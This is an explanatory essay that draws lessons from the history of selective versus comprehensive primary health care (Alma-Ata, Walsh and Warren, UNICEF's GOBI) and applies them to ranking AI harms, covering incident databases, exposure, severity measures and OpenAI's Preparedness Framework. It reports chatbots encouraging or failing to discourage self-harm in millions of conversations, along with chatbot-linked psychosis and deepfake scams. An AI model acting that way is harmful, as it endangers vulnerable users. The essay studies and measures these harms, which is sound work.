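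The International Conference on Primary Health Care's *Declaration of Alma-Ata* (1978) called health a fundamental human right and set a goal that by 2000 everyone would be healthy enough to lead a socially and economically productive life. Primary health care was to include at least eight things: health education, food and nutrition, safe water and sanitation, maternal and child care (including family planning), immunisation, control of local diseases, treatment of common illnesses and injuries, and essential drugs. Communities would help plan and run it, and other sectors such as farming, education and housing would contribute. The declaration gave no budget but suggested that countries could free up money by spending less on weapons.

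### Walsh and Warren's short list

Julia Walsh of Harvard and Kenneth Warren of the Rockefeller Foundation admired this goal but thought it was unaffordable. The World Bank had estimated that even basic services for the poor in developing countries would cost $5.4 billion to $9.3 billion by 2000 for initial investment and training alone. *Selective Primary Health Care*, first published in 1979, proposed tackling a few diseases until comprehensive care was available to all (Walsh and Warren, 1980).

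"Selective Primary Health Care", a 1979 paper, ranked infections by their prevalence (how many people had them), morbidity (how badly they disabled people), mortality (how likely they were to kill) and the feasibility of controlling them, including the cost. Lassa fever had killed 30% to 66% of patients in known outbreaks, but nobody knew how it spread and there was no vaccine. Roundworm infected a billion people but rarely did serious harm, and people who were treated soon caught it again. Malaria was less deadly than Lassa fever and less common than roundworm, but the paper gave it the highest priority of the three because it killed about a million African children a year and spraying or drugs could often prevent it.

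This method is better than ranking diseases by burden alone, because a disease that nobody can control gets a low priority however much harm it does. Walsh and Warren put diarrhoeal diseases, measles, malaria, whooping cough, schistosomiasis and neonatal tetanus in their top group. They put respiratory infections in the middle group, even though these were a leading killer of children, because the available measures were few, expensive and of doubtful value. Penicillin injections had halved deaths among children with signs of pneumonia in Narangwal, a project in India, but they wanted more evidence before recommending the injections on a large scale.

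"Selective Primary Health Care" (1979) recommended research on diseases that were hard to treat, such as leprosy. It estimated that a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of childhood diarrhoea, would take five years and $10 million to $12 million to develop. The first rotavirus vaccines to stay in use arrived in 2006.

Walsh and Warren proposed a package for women of childbearing age and children up to the age of three. Children would get vaccines against measles, diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and those in malarial areas would get the drug chloroquine for fevers. Pregnant women would get a tetanus vaccine. Health workers would encourage breastfeeding and hand out oral rehydration salts, which replace the fluid and minerals children lose through diarrhoea. A mobile team could deliver all this by visiting every four to six months. If it reached half the mothers and children,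 they expected measles deaths to fall by at least half and malaria deaths by a quarter.

#### What the costs show

Their cost estimates, in the dollars of the time, strongly favoured the package:

| Programme | Cost per person | Cost per infant or child death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Selective care from mobile teams | $0.25 a year | $200 to $250 |
| Spraying against malaria | $2 a year | $600 (infants only) |
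| Basic care from village health workers (median) | $2 a year | $700 |
| Community water and sanitation | $30 to $54 to build | $3,600 to $4,300 |

The comparison was not quite fair. Nobody had yet run a selective programme of this kind, so its figures were projections, while the figures for basic care came from real projects. The cost of those projects ranged from $144 to $20,000 per death averted. The low figure came from medical care for infants at Narangwal, which was cheaper per death averted than the selective package. Walsh and Warren also counted only deaths. They acknowledged that a nearby water supply frees women from hours of carrying water and can irrigate a garden, but the table's figure for water did not include these benefits.

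A programme can have a low cost per death prevented and still prevent few of the deaths in a district. Walsh and Warren estimated that selective care in a rural African district of 500,000 people would cost $125,000 a year and prevent 500 to 625 deaths. At the birth and death rates they assumed, about 3,400 infants would die there each year, as well as many older children.

At the median figures, basic care would cost $1 million and prevent about 1,400 deaths. Moving from the selective package to basic care would therefore cost roughly $1,000 for each additional death prevented. This estimate is crude because the medians come from different projects, but it suggests that a very poor district should start with the selective package and a richer one should go beyond it. Walsh and Warren called their strategy "interim", which fits this reading.

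Spraying looks better if adult deaths are included, at about $250 per death averted. But insecticides made up a third of the budget, and the replacements for DDT cost five to ten times as much. Where mosquitoes had become resistant, the cost per death averted would rise to between about $580 and $1,000, even if the new insecticide worked equally well.

### UNICEF's child survival campaign

James Grant, who became head of UNICEF in 1980, turned the short list into a worldwide campaign. Public health experts had been arguing that a few simple supplies could prevent about half of child deaths in the developing world, and an article in The New York Review of Books describes this as a revelation for Grant. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 1982-1983* (1982) launched the "child survival and development revolution". Its four measures had the acronym GOBI:

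- *Growth monitoring*: weighing infants regularly and plotting the results on a chart, so that mothers can spot undernutrition early.
- *Oral rehydration*: giving children with diarrhoea a solution of salts and sugar.
- *Breastfeeding*: encouraging mothers to feed infants only breast milk for the first months.
- *Immunisation*: vaccinating children against six diseases, including measles and polio.

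This list left out Walsh and Warren's malaria drugs and added growth monitoring. Its four measures were easy to count, which helped to attract donors. Neither list included treatment for schistosomiasis, although the disease was one of Walsh and Warren's six top priorities, and neither covered respiratory infections. Cueto explains that treating respiratory infections seemed to require antibiotics, which health workers without medical training could not legally give in many of the affected countries. A short list can therefore leave out a major cause of death because of a rule about who may hand out drugs, even when an effective drug exists.

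Immunisation was the campaign's main success. *Alma-Ata 30 years on* (Lawn, Rohde and colleagues, 2008) reports that the share of the world's children who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from 20% to 75% in ten years. In Colombia, where teachers, priests and police officers helped, coverage of infants rose from 9% in 1975 to 87% in 1990. UNICEF credited its target of 80% by 1990 with helping to raise coverage, as quoted in *Goals of the World Summit for Children and Their Implications for Health*. WHO had already laid some of the groundwork through its own immunisation programme, which started in 1974.

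Global immunisation coverage had fallen back to 71% by 1999, which Lawn and colleagues attribute to weaker leadership, less use of data, little public sense of ownership, and a failure to reach the poor. The rest of GOBI did less well, and *The WHO and Primary Health Care during the 1980s* (2015) describes its overall impact as mild. Many mothers found the growth charts difficult to use, and oral rehydration treated children's diarrhoea without cleaning the water that caused it.

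According to Gautam's *Reflections on Child Survival Revolution*, about 20 million children a year died in the 1960s, compared with 7.6 million in 2010. The child survival campaign did not cause the whole fall, which began before 1982 and continued while incomes, schooling and water supplies improved. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) gives a better estimate for vaccines alone. It used models of each disease to compare the past 50 years with a world without the vaccines, and found that immunisation had saved 154 million lives and accounted for about 40% of the fall in infant mortality. These figures depend on guesses about what would have happened without vaccines, but even half as many lives saved would make immunisation one of the most successful health programmes ever.

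### The case against selective care

Some critics thought Walsh and Warren had done the wrong calculation. Berman (1982), in *Selective primary health care*, argued that cost-effectiveness alone was not enough to plan by, and proposed judging programmes against several objectives. Unger and Killingsworth (1986), in *Selective primary health care*, pointed out that selective care addressed only five to eight diseases, almost all of them childhood illnesses. They thought the data supporting it were weak, and that agencies had adopted it mainly because of political and economic constraints.

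Oscar Gish called Walsh and Warren's proposal "old wine in new bottles", according to Rifkin and Walt's *Why Health Improves* (1986). He believed that they had revived the old argument about vertical and horizontal programmes and ignored existing clinics and staff. This is a serious objection, because the cost of a vaccination campaign depends on whether it can use existing refrigerators and nurses, and its results may not last if no clinic continues the work.

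Rifkin and Walt thought the two sides' more basic disagreement was about who controls health and how long it takes to improve. Supporters of selective care expected professionals to choose the treatments, deliver them and see results fairly soon. Rifkin and Walt believed that health depends mainly on people's own choices and on the social, political and economic conditions that limit those choices. They thought doctors could contribute to better health but not determine it, and that large improvements would take a long time. They concluded that anyone who accepts one approach has to reject the other.

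Their practical examples are more convincing than this conclusion. In one Bangladeshi project meant to save infants, 40% of the rehydration packets went to people over 14 and only 3% to infants under one. Many parents who knew how to make the solution didn't use it, partly because they had their own ideas about what diarrhoea was and how to treat it. Clinics weighed children but often did nothing for those who were underweight. These examples show that a cheap treatment needs a working health service and the trust of its users. But a government can vaccinate children this year while it spends the next twenty years building clinics and schools.

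Other critics saw a political motive. Newell described the advocates of selective care as counter-revolutionaries who had ignored the ideas of power, ownership, equity and dignity behind primary health care. Banerji (1999), in *A Fundamental Shift in the Approach to International Health by WHO, UNICEF*, went further and accused rich countries of inventing selective care to protect their commercial and political interests. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Walsh and Warren's paper, which called total primary health care for everyone the best solution. A more plausible explanation is that selective care was meant to be temporary but became permanent because donors liked it. Walsh and Warren had set no date or test for moving on to comprehensive care.

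#### The reply

Warren (1988), in *The evolution of selective primary health care*, answered that both approaches were acceptable. By then, selective care had broadened beyond individual diseases to include the role of education and farming. Warren agreed with Rifkin and Walt that how countries develop needed more research, but thought research on technology was just as important.

Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity within primary health care*, argued that planners with little money have to set priorities, and that new technology, such as better seeds and water pumps, had often improved people's lives. But Walsh also wrote that large selective programmes had lacked impact on health, probably because planners had paid too little attention to community involvement, politics, finance and management. Walsh therefore conceded much of the critics' case about delivery, though not their objection to ranking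 diseases.

### Do people who escape one disease die of another?

Rifkin and Walt cited a measles vaccination project in Kasongo, in what was then Zaire, that reduced deaths from measles but not deaths overall, because children died from other causes instead. If this were typical, Walsh and Warren's estimates would be far too optimistic, because they assumed that each death prevented from a disease reduced total deaths by one.

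Later evidence suggests it wasn't typical. Aaby, Samb and colleagues (1995), in *Non-specific beneficial effect of measles immunisation*, reviewed studies from several developing countries and found that vaccinated children were 30% to 86% less likely to die of any cause, a larger reduction than preventing measles deaths alone could explain. Most of these studies compared vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, so part of the gap may exist because healthier or better-off families were more likely to get the vaccine. Still, the results make it unlikely that children saved from measles usually died of something else soon afterwards.

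PEPFAR, a very large vertical programme against HIV that the United States set up in 2003, provides a newer test. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid, Holmes and colleagues, 2012) compared adult deaths from all causes in the African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its money with those in other African countries. Deaths fell faster in the PEPFAR countries, and the researchers estimated that the programme had prevented about 740,000 deaths between 2004 and 2008. Because the study counted deaths from every cause, it would have detected a large rise in adult deaths from other diseases, but it would not have detected harm to children.

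The main worry was that HIV money would draw nurses and managers away from other work. Grépin (2012, Health Affairs) studied HIV aid and the use of other health services in sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010. In some countries, HIV aid appeared to crowd out childhood immunisation, especially where health workers were scarcest. But some maternal services improved, such as blood tests during pregnancy, perhaps because HIV programmes needed the same tests.

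Donors didn't choose countries at random, so other differences between the countries could explain part of these results. The pattern still makes sense, because a disease programme is likely to help services that share its laboratories and clinics, and to harm those that compete with it for the same few nurses. A donor entering a country with very few health workers should therefore pay to train more as part of the programme.

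### How comprehensive care performed

Many governments never seriously tried the Alma-Ata plan. During the 1980s, debt and spending cuts left poor countries with less money for health, and many doctors resisted working with lay health workers. Cueto notes that some military regimes endorsed the declaration and then did nothing to carry it out. The failure to reach "health for all" by 2000 is therefore weak evidence against comprehensive care, though it does show that governments can easily ignore an ambitious plan that has no budget.

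Lawn and colleagues report that almost no evaluations compared the two approaches. Some pilot projects were promising. At Jamkhed, in India, infant deaths fell from 97 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 39 in 1976, while a comparison area still had 90. At Narangwal, infant mortality was 70 per 1,000 in villages with medical care and 130 in villages without it. Villages that got extra food as well as medical care did slightly worse than those with medical care alone, at 81, which probably shows how much chance and local differences can affect a small study.

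These pilots are better evidence than a national trend because they had comparison areas, but pilots often have unusually committed staff, which national services may lack. Walsh and Warren cite an outside evaluation of primary care in Ghana, which found that a third to a half of people in the districts lived beyond the effective reach of a health unit and that trained midwives supervised only about a fifth of births.

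In 1985, the Rockefeller Foundation held a conference on four places that had achieved good health at low cost: China, Costa Rica, Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala. Warren, who ran it, attributed their success to adequate nutrition, widespread education and fair access to health services. Rifkin and Walt took this as a sign that supporters of targeting a few diseases were starting to accept a broader approach. The cases show that poor countries can become healthy, but not which policies were responsible, because the organisers picked places that had succeeded and other countries might have had the same policies and poor results.

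Brazil provides stronger evidence. Its Family Health Programme, which sends teams of doctors, nurses and community workers to look after whole neighbourhoods, expanded at different speeds in different states. Macinko, Guanais and Marinho de Souza (2006), in *Evaluation of the impact of the Family Health Program on infant mortality in Brazil*, used those differences to separate the programme's effects from national trends. After allowing for factors such as clean water and women's literacy, they found that a 10% increase in coverage was associated with a 4.5% fall in infant mortality. States that expanded the programme quickly may also have been improving in other ways, but this is decent evidence that general care can save lives on a national scale.

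*Comprehensive versus selective primary health care* (2004) judges the selective model inadequate because preventable diseases remained a major problem after years of spending on disease-specific programmes. That seems too harsh. A measles programme should be judged against what would have happened without it, and the persistence of other diseases is mainly a reason to do more.

### Diagonal programmes

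A *diagonal programme* uses money meant for particular diseases to build systems that many services can share. An HIV programme might pay for a laboratory that also tests for tuberculosis, or a vaccination programme might buy refrigerators and train managers for a whole district. The name reflects a compromise between vertical and horizontal programmes, and Lawn and colleagues trace it to a Lancet series on Mexico.

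Disease programmes can save a lot of money by sharing a team. Walsh and Warren describe a mobile clinic trip in Botswana that reached 753 patients and cost $951, of which $430 went on drugs and $521 on transport, equipment and salaries. If five disease programmes had each sent their own team, they would have spent about $2,600 on transport, equipment and salaries, or over $3,000 including drugs. The real saving would be smaller than this suggests, but still large, because a team that treats five diseases needs more time and training than a team that treats one.

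Countries have often added services step by step. Lawn and colleagues describe "child health days", which began as a way to bring polio vaccines to remote families. Many countries later used them to provide vitamin A, deworming pills and even family planning. Thailand, Malaysia and Mexico built comprehensive health systems after starting with programmes like GOBI. This is good evidence against Rifkin and Walt's claim that the two approaches can't mix. But starting with a few services doesn't guarantee that a country will add more. Bangladesh kept to a limited range, and immunisation coverage in Nigeria stayed low.

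Some problems also can't be solved by adding a task to a visiting team's schedule. A woman who bleeds heavily during childbirth needs a skilled midwife and a hospital that day. Newborn babies got little attention for years, partly because campaigners for mothers and for children competed with each other. According to Lawn and colleagues, more than 15 years passed after a global campaign for safe motherhood began in 1988 before the world noticed that 4 million newborns were dying each year. A diagonal programme still needs somebody to look for large problems that none of its funders has chosen.

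### From priority pathogens to pathogen families

WHO has recently widened its approach to a different problem, preparing for future epidemics. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it drew up a short list of diseases that urgently needed research. The 2018 version included Ebola, Lassa fever, Zika and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. It also included "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease, less than two years before Covid-19 emerged.

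In 2024, WHO published *Pathogens Prioritization*, in which more than 200 scientists assessed 1,652 pathogens, covering 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria. They recommended research on whole families, including those that don't currently look likely to cause a pandemic. Researchers would study one or more *prototype pathogens* in each family in depth, to learn things that should also apply to the rest of the family. If an unfamiliar member of that family then started an epidemic, they could adapt existing vaccine designs, tests and drugs.

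The main reason for the change is that nobody can reliably predict which pathogen will cause the next pandemic. WHO compared researchers who study only familiar threats to people looking for lost keys under a street light. Coronavirus research shows how the alternative can work. Scientists studying MERS had found a small change that holds the virus's spike protein, which it uses to enter cells, in the shape that best trains the immune system. In January 2020 they used the same change to design vaccines against Covid-19, which had not been on any list.

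WHO's 2024 report still rates pathogen families by risk and names more than 30 priority pathogens, so it combines a longer list with broader research. Knowledge about one virus doesn't always transfer to others in its family. Closely related viruses cause yellow fever and dengue, and an excellent yellow fever vaccine has existed since the 1930s. But the first dengue vaccine didn't reach the market until 2015, and it increased the risk of severe illness in people who had never had dengue before.

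## Does the disease-burden comparison hold for AI?

Health planners can argue over which diseases to target because they know roughly how many people each one kills or disables. A similar comparison for AI would need a count of the harms, a measure of exposure (how many people could be harmed, or how many uses could cause harm), a common unit for comparing harms, and a way to tell which harms AI caused. Most AI failure modes lack at least one of these. Crashes of self-driving cars in California come closest to having all four.

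### Counting harms

Most counts of AI harm start from the news. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news stories that people submit, merges all reports of an event into one numbered entry. It had reached number 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor listing about 17,600 incidents and *hazards*, meaning events that could have caused harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled entries from both collections and a third, AIAAIC, without removing duplicates, so one event could be counted three times.

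A harm enters these records only if a journalist covers it and somebody then adds the story. This skews them in several ways:

- *Language and size.* *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.
- *Speed.* Sudden, alarming events make the news, but slow harms rarely do. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence on chatbots as an example of a harm that its method probably undercounts.
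- *Attention.* Reports increase when the public becomes more interested in AI. As AI becomes routine, individual incidents may get less coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes both effects, which push the count in opposite directions.
- *Editors' choices.* A cluster of incidents from Kosovo appeared in the database this summer because Atherton, an editor there, had gone looking for older local reports.

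These biases could badly distort a ranking. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Misuse by malicious actors made up 38% of them, and socioeconomic and environmental harms made up less than 2%. Yet the second category includes power centralisation and competitive dynamics, two of the five most severe risks in the Delphi study. News reports record scams more readily than gradual shifts of power because a scam has a victim and a date.

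Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the database against better records, because companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the database's monthly counts of self-driving incidents from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.12, so one series explained about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for delays in news coverage barely improved the correlation.

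The comparison is a little harsh, because the database recorded at most four such incidents a month, which makes any correlation noisy, and many collisions are too minor to make the news. The database might still record fatal crashes fairly well, but it clearly can't show whether collisions in general are becoming more common.

Voluntary reporting has similar limits in aviation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA, which collects voluntary safety reports, states that they can't show how often a problem occurs. Such reports are still useful for learning how things go wrong. Mandatory reports would be better for counting problems, but the EU and California require them only for some AI systems and don't require regulators to publish them.

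### Measuring exposure

Turning a count of incidents into a rate requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. If crashes double while miles driven quadruple, the crash rate per mile halves. In California, where companies must also report their mileage, Abraham and colleagues found that recorded incidents stayed about level from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, but without the mileage data they could not have estimated the rate.

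Few other failure modes have exposure data comparable to a mileage record. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research. *Personal exposure* comes from using AI directly, for example by asking a chatbot for medical advice. *Ambient exposure* comes from AI that other people and institutions use. For example, someone who has never used ChatGPT may still have an insurer that uses AI to judge their claims.

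Surveys can measure some personal exposure. In one US survey of 1,163 adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among people without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. Company data would miss this difference because it covers only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on it to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Ambient exposure is harder to measure because people often don't know that an institution has used AI on them.

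Exposure to deliberate attacks may be the hardest to measure, because criminals don't report how often they use AI and failed attacks often go unnoticed. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tried to estimate trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams but concluded that the evidence was too weak to classify either. This is a serious gap for a burden table, because cyberattacks are on almost every short list of AI dangers.

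### Finding a common unit

The DALY could measure deaths, injuries and mental illness caused by AI, but not a wrongful arrest, a leaked medical record or a rigged election. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates *tangible* harms, such as a broken arm or lost income, from *intangible* ones, such as a loss of trust. It points out that people often disagree about whether an intangible harm has happened, which makes it hard to agree on how bad it was.

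Even trained reviewers disagree about how severe AI harms are. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each of ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several AI models matched this level of agreement, but it is so low that matching it is little evidence that the ratings are reliable. However, the sample was tiny, and the reviewers settled their differences after discussion.

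Tempest-Walters (2025) argues in *Toward AI epidemiology* that researchers should standardise their measurements of AI before making claims about whole populations. The argument draws on the history of cholesterol tests, which were too inconsistent for researchers to compare populations until a US programme gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method.

One way to get a common unit is to choose exchange rates between types of harm. Wisakanto and colleagues propose six severity levels, each of which equates a number of deaths with an amount of financial damage and a number of lost jobs. They used a fast-growing number sequence to set the upper limit on deaths for each level, then converted those limits into the other units. This makes comparisons possible, but the exchange rates have less empirical support than disability weights, which at least come from surveys.

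#### AI Harmonics

Another approach is to use only rankings, which don't require anyone to say how much worse one harm is than another. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, analysed 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, each recording a type of harm and a group that suffered it. They ranked nine groups by how serious it is when AI harms them, from artists at 1 to the general public at 9, and scored each type of harm by how far it fell on the higher-ranked groups. Their formula simplifies to:

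score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Financial harms came last at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention.

The scores don't support that conclusion very well, because they ignore how many people each harm affects and how badly. A type of harm with a single annotation, naming the general public, would score 0.94, while one with a thousand annotations, all of workers who had died, would score 0.5. The order of the harm types hardly changed when the researchers randomly swapped a few neighbouring groups in the ranking. But with a completely different ranking of the groups, the score for political and economic harms could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86.

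Giudici and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *AI Harmonics*, later tried other measures on the MIT tracker's severity ratings. When they measured how far direct harms reached the higher severity levels, malicious content ranked first and environmental harm last. The order reversed when they measured how concentrated the ratings were across severity levels. Environmental harm ranked first because nearly every incident had the same rating for it, the lowest above zero. They caution that a high concentration score doesn't mean a harm is more severe or more common. A planner who mistook the score for a measure of burden would prioritize environmental harm, even though the incidents hardly ever caused it.

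### Deciding what AI caused

Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as an AI harm only if it would not have happened without the AI's behaviour. This test is easy to apply when a robot hits a pedestrian, but much harder when a person becomes delusional after months of talking to a chatbot. According to *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), nobody yet knows whether chatbots can cause lasting psychosis in people with no history of it and no unusual risk factors. People who are already unwell may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

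AI often resembles a risk factor more than a disease. If heavy chatbot use makes some teenagers depressed, their illness already appears in a disease table under depression. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, can estimate the share of cases due to a risk factor:

share = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people exposed, and R is how many times as likely they are to fall ill because of the exposure. If 10% of teenagers used chatbots heavily and this made them 1.5 times as likely to become depressed, chatbots would account for about 5% of teenage depression. The share would be 9% if heavy use doubled their risk, and zero if it had no effect.

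Parikh and colleagues outline a study that could help estimate R. Researchers would follow teenagers aged 13 to 17 who had never had a depression diagnosis, record their chatbot use for a year, and see who became depressed. They would have to allow for differences in earlier mental health, family income and social media use. The chatbot might also change several times during the study, a problem that tobacco researchers mostly avoided.

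Even when AI clearly caused a harm, it may be impossible to tell which system did. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. A victim may know that a scam video appeared on Facebook but not which tool the scammer used to make it. Not knowing the system matters more to a regulator trying to fix a failure mode than to a funder choosing between several.

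### Tracking trends instead of totals

Public health agencies often have to act before they have good counts, as they did early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Abraham and colleagues suggest judging which of six phases an AI harm has reached:

1. No recorded cases.
2. Rare cases.
3. Rapid growth, without effective controls.
4. A steady, high level, without effective controls.
5. A steady but lower level, with controls that work.
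6. Rare cases, with controls that work.

The researchers don't think a formula can assign these phases reliably. When they applied the same rules to news reports and to California's collision reports, the resulting phases matched in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance. They recommend that experts assign the phases, using the data as one input. For example, the full set of rules put deepfakes in phase five, but the researchers used their judgement and chose phase four because they had seen no evidence that any control had brought lasting improvement.

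Mengesha and colleagues classify trends instead. They estimate how exposure and harm per use have changed between two periods, which is often easier than estimating totals. If a database records one case in fifty in both periods, the missing cases don't affect the trend. The method fails if the share of cases recorded changes.

The researchers tested it on US conversations in which people sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which they estimated at 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share fell from 60% to about a third while the number rose by two-thirds. The researchers classify this as "mitigating", but gave that label only a 59% probability after allowing for uncertainty in their estimates.

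A burden table would use the rising total, but the falling share is better evidence that safeguards were improving. Neither figure measures how many people were hurt, since a bad reply doesn't always lead to self-harm. Most of the inputs came from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which the researchers assumed applied to other chatbots. The estimates are rough but far more informative than the incident records in the OECD's monitor, where Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025 after removing duplicates and general reports.

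### Where AI differs from disease

Disease burden is mostly observed, and researchers can check their models against countries with good records. No country has records of an AI catastrophe, so a ranking by recorded harm would put the worst failure modes at the bottom until one of them had caused a catastrophe. This lack of records favours a focused programme that reserves money for severe harms before they happen, but it also makes it harder to know which severe harms to choose.

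Unlike diseases, attackers can change their methods on purpose. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT over years, but a scammer can switch from cloned voices to fake videos in an afternoon. If a safeguard blocks 80% of voice scams, but three-quarters of the blocked scammers succeed with video instead, it prevents only 20% of the harm. This favours a more comprehensive programme that covers close substitutes together. The argument is weaker for the most extreme attacks, because someone who fails to make a biological weapon probably has few equally deadly alternatives.

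AI models also change faster than most diseases. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable replies in about 60% of self-harm conversations in July 2025 and 8% by October. The latest Global Burden of Disease results came out two years after the year they describe, a delay that is acceptable for heart disease but would be far too long for chatbots. Rapid change is a reason to monitor many failure modes and be ready to move money between them, but it doesn't require funding all of them, since a focused programme can revise its list every few months.

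A single AI model might write a scam, give dangerous medical advice and leak private data. This favours a comprehensive programme when one repair to the model would reduce several of these harms, much as feeding undernourished children reduces deaths from both pneumonia and diarrhoea.

Some AI harms are also much harder to reverse than others. Uber suspended its self-driving operations immediately after a fatal crash in 2018. Nobody could withdraw deepfake software in the same way, because people had copied it thousands of times before any regulator was ready to act. Abraham and colleagues estimate that deepfake harm rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for at least 43 months. Dangers like this favour early, focused work, because a programme that waits for recorded harm may start too late to withdraw the technology.

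### Comparing known deaths with a possible catastrophe

Suppose one AI failure mode kills 500 people every year, while another has never killed anyone but could cause an event that kills 1 million. The expected toll of the second depends on how likely the event is:

| Annual probability of the event | Expected deaths a year | Larger expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | Possible catastrophe |
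| 0.1% | 1,000 | Possible catastrophe |
| 0.05% | 500 | Equal |
| 0.01% | 100 | Known deaths |
| 0.001% | 10 | Known deaths |

The order reverses at a forecast of 0.05%. A 20% error in the count of known deaths would move that threshold only to 0.04% or 0.06%, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the forecast. The concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk differed by a factor of about 170 on a single question, which makes a thousandfold range less extreme than it may seem.

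Waiting is a poor way to find out who is right. Even if the true probability were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. Someone who started by thinking 1% and 0.001% were equally likely to be correct should still give the higher figure a 47% chance after ten years without a catastrophe. By contrast, a year or two of good records would show whether the first failure mode kills about 500 people a year.

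Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100. That's a sensible rule for publishing statistics, but a funder still has to decide how much to budget for the catastrophe, even if the amount is zero.

Which harm comes first depends on how the estimates are averaged. If 1% and 0.001% are equally likely to be right, the average probability is about 0.5%, or 5,000 expected deaths a year, and the catastrophe comes first. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude. That gives about 0.03%, or 316 deaths a year, and the known harm comes first. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected deaths if the two probabilities are equally likely to be correct. On that calculation, the catastrophe should come first for anyone who gives the 1% figure more than about a 5% chance of being right.

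The effect on a budget can be large. Suppose a funder has 60 units of money and faces the returns curve from the earlier worked example. It should spend practically everything on the catastrophe if it knew the probability was 1%, and nothing on it if it knew the probability was 0.001%. If it thought the two probabilities were equally likely, it should spend about 53 units on the catastrophe and 7 on the known harm. Learning the true probability would be worth about 12.5 units, a fifth of the budget, so research that narrows the range could easily pay for itself.

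Marginal cost-effectiveness depends on how much of the expected harm additional money would prevent. Suppose $10 million could either prevent half of the 500 known deaths each year or cut the catastrophe's probability by a tenth. Spending it on the known deaths would prevent 250 deaths a year. Spending it on the catastrophe would prevent more expected deaths only if the catastrophe's annual probability were above 0.25%, five times the probability above which it has the greater expected harm.

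A ranking can therefore support coarse decisions. If experts agreed that the catastrophe's probability was between 0.1% and 1%, its expected toll would exceed 500 deaths anywhere in that range, so the ranking would hold. If the range is 0.001% to 1%, the ranking can show that the catastrophe deserves serious attention, but not that it deserves more money than the known harm.

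## Which failure modes do AI companies and laws single out?

Nobody has a reliable ranking of AI failure modes by expected harm, but the companies that build advanced models still have to decide which dangers to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) probably makes the clearest case for a short list. This voluntary policy sets out which dangerous capabilities OpenAI looks for in its models and what the company should do when it finds them. The current version dates from April 2025, when OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy because its models were approaching or reaching the policy's highest danger levels.

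### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a path by which the capability would lead to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
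- *Net new*: without advanced AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using tools from about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

Three *tracked categories* meet the criteria. Each has two thresholds:

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
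| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

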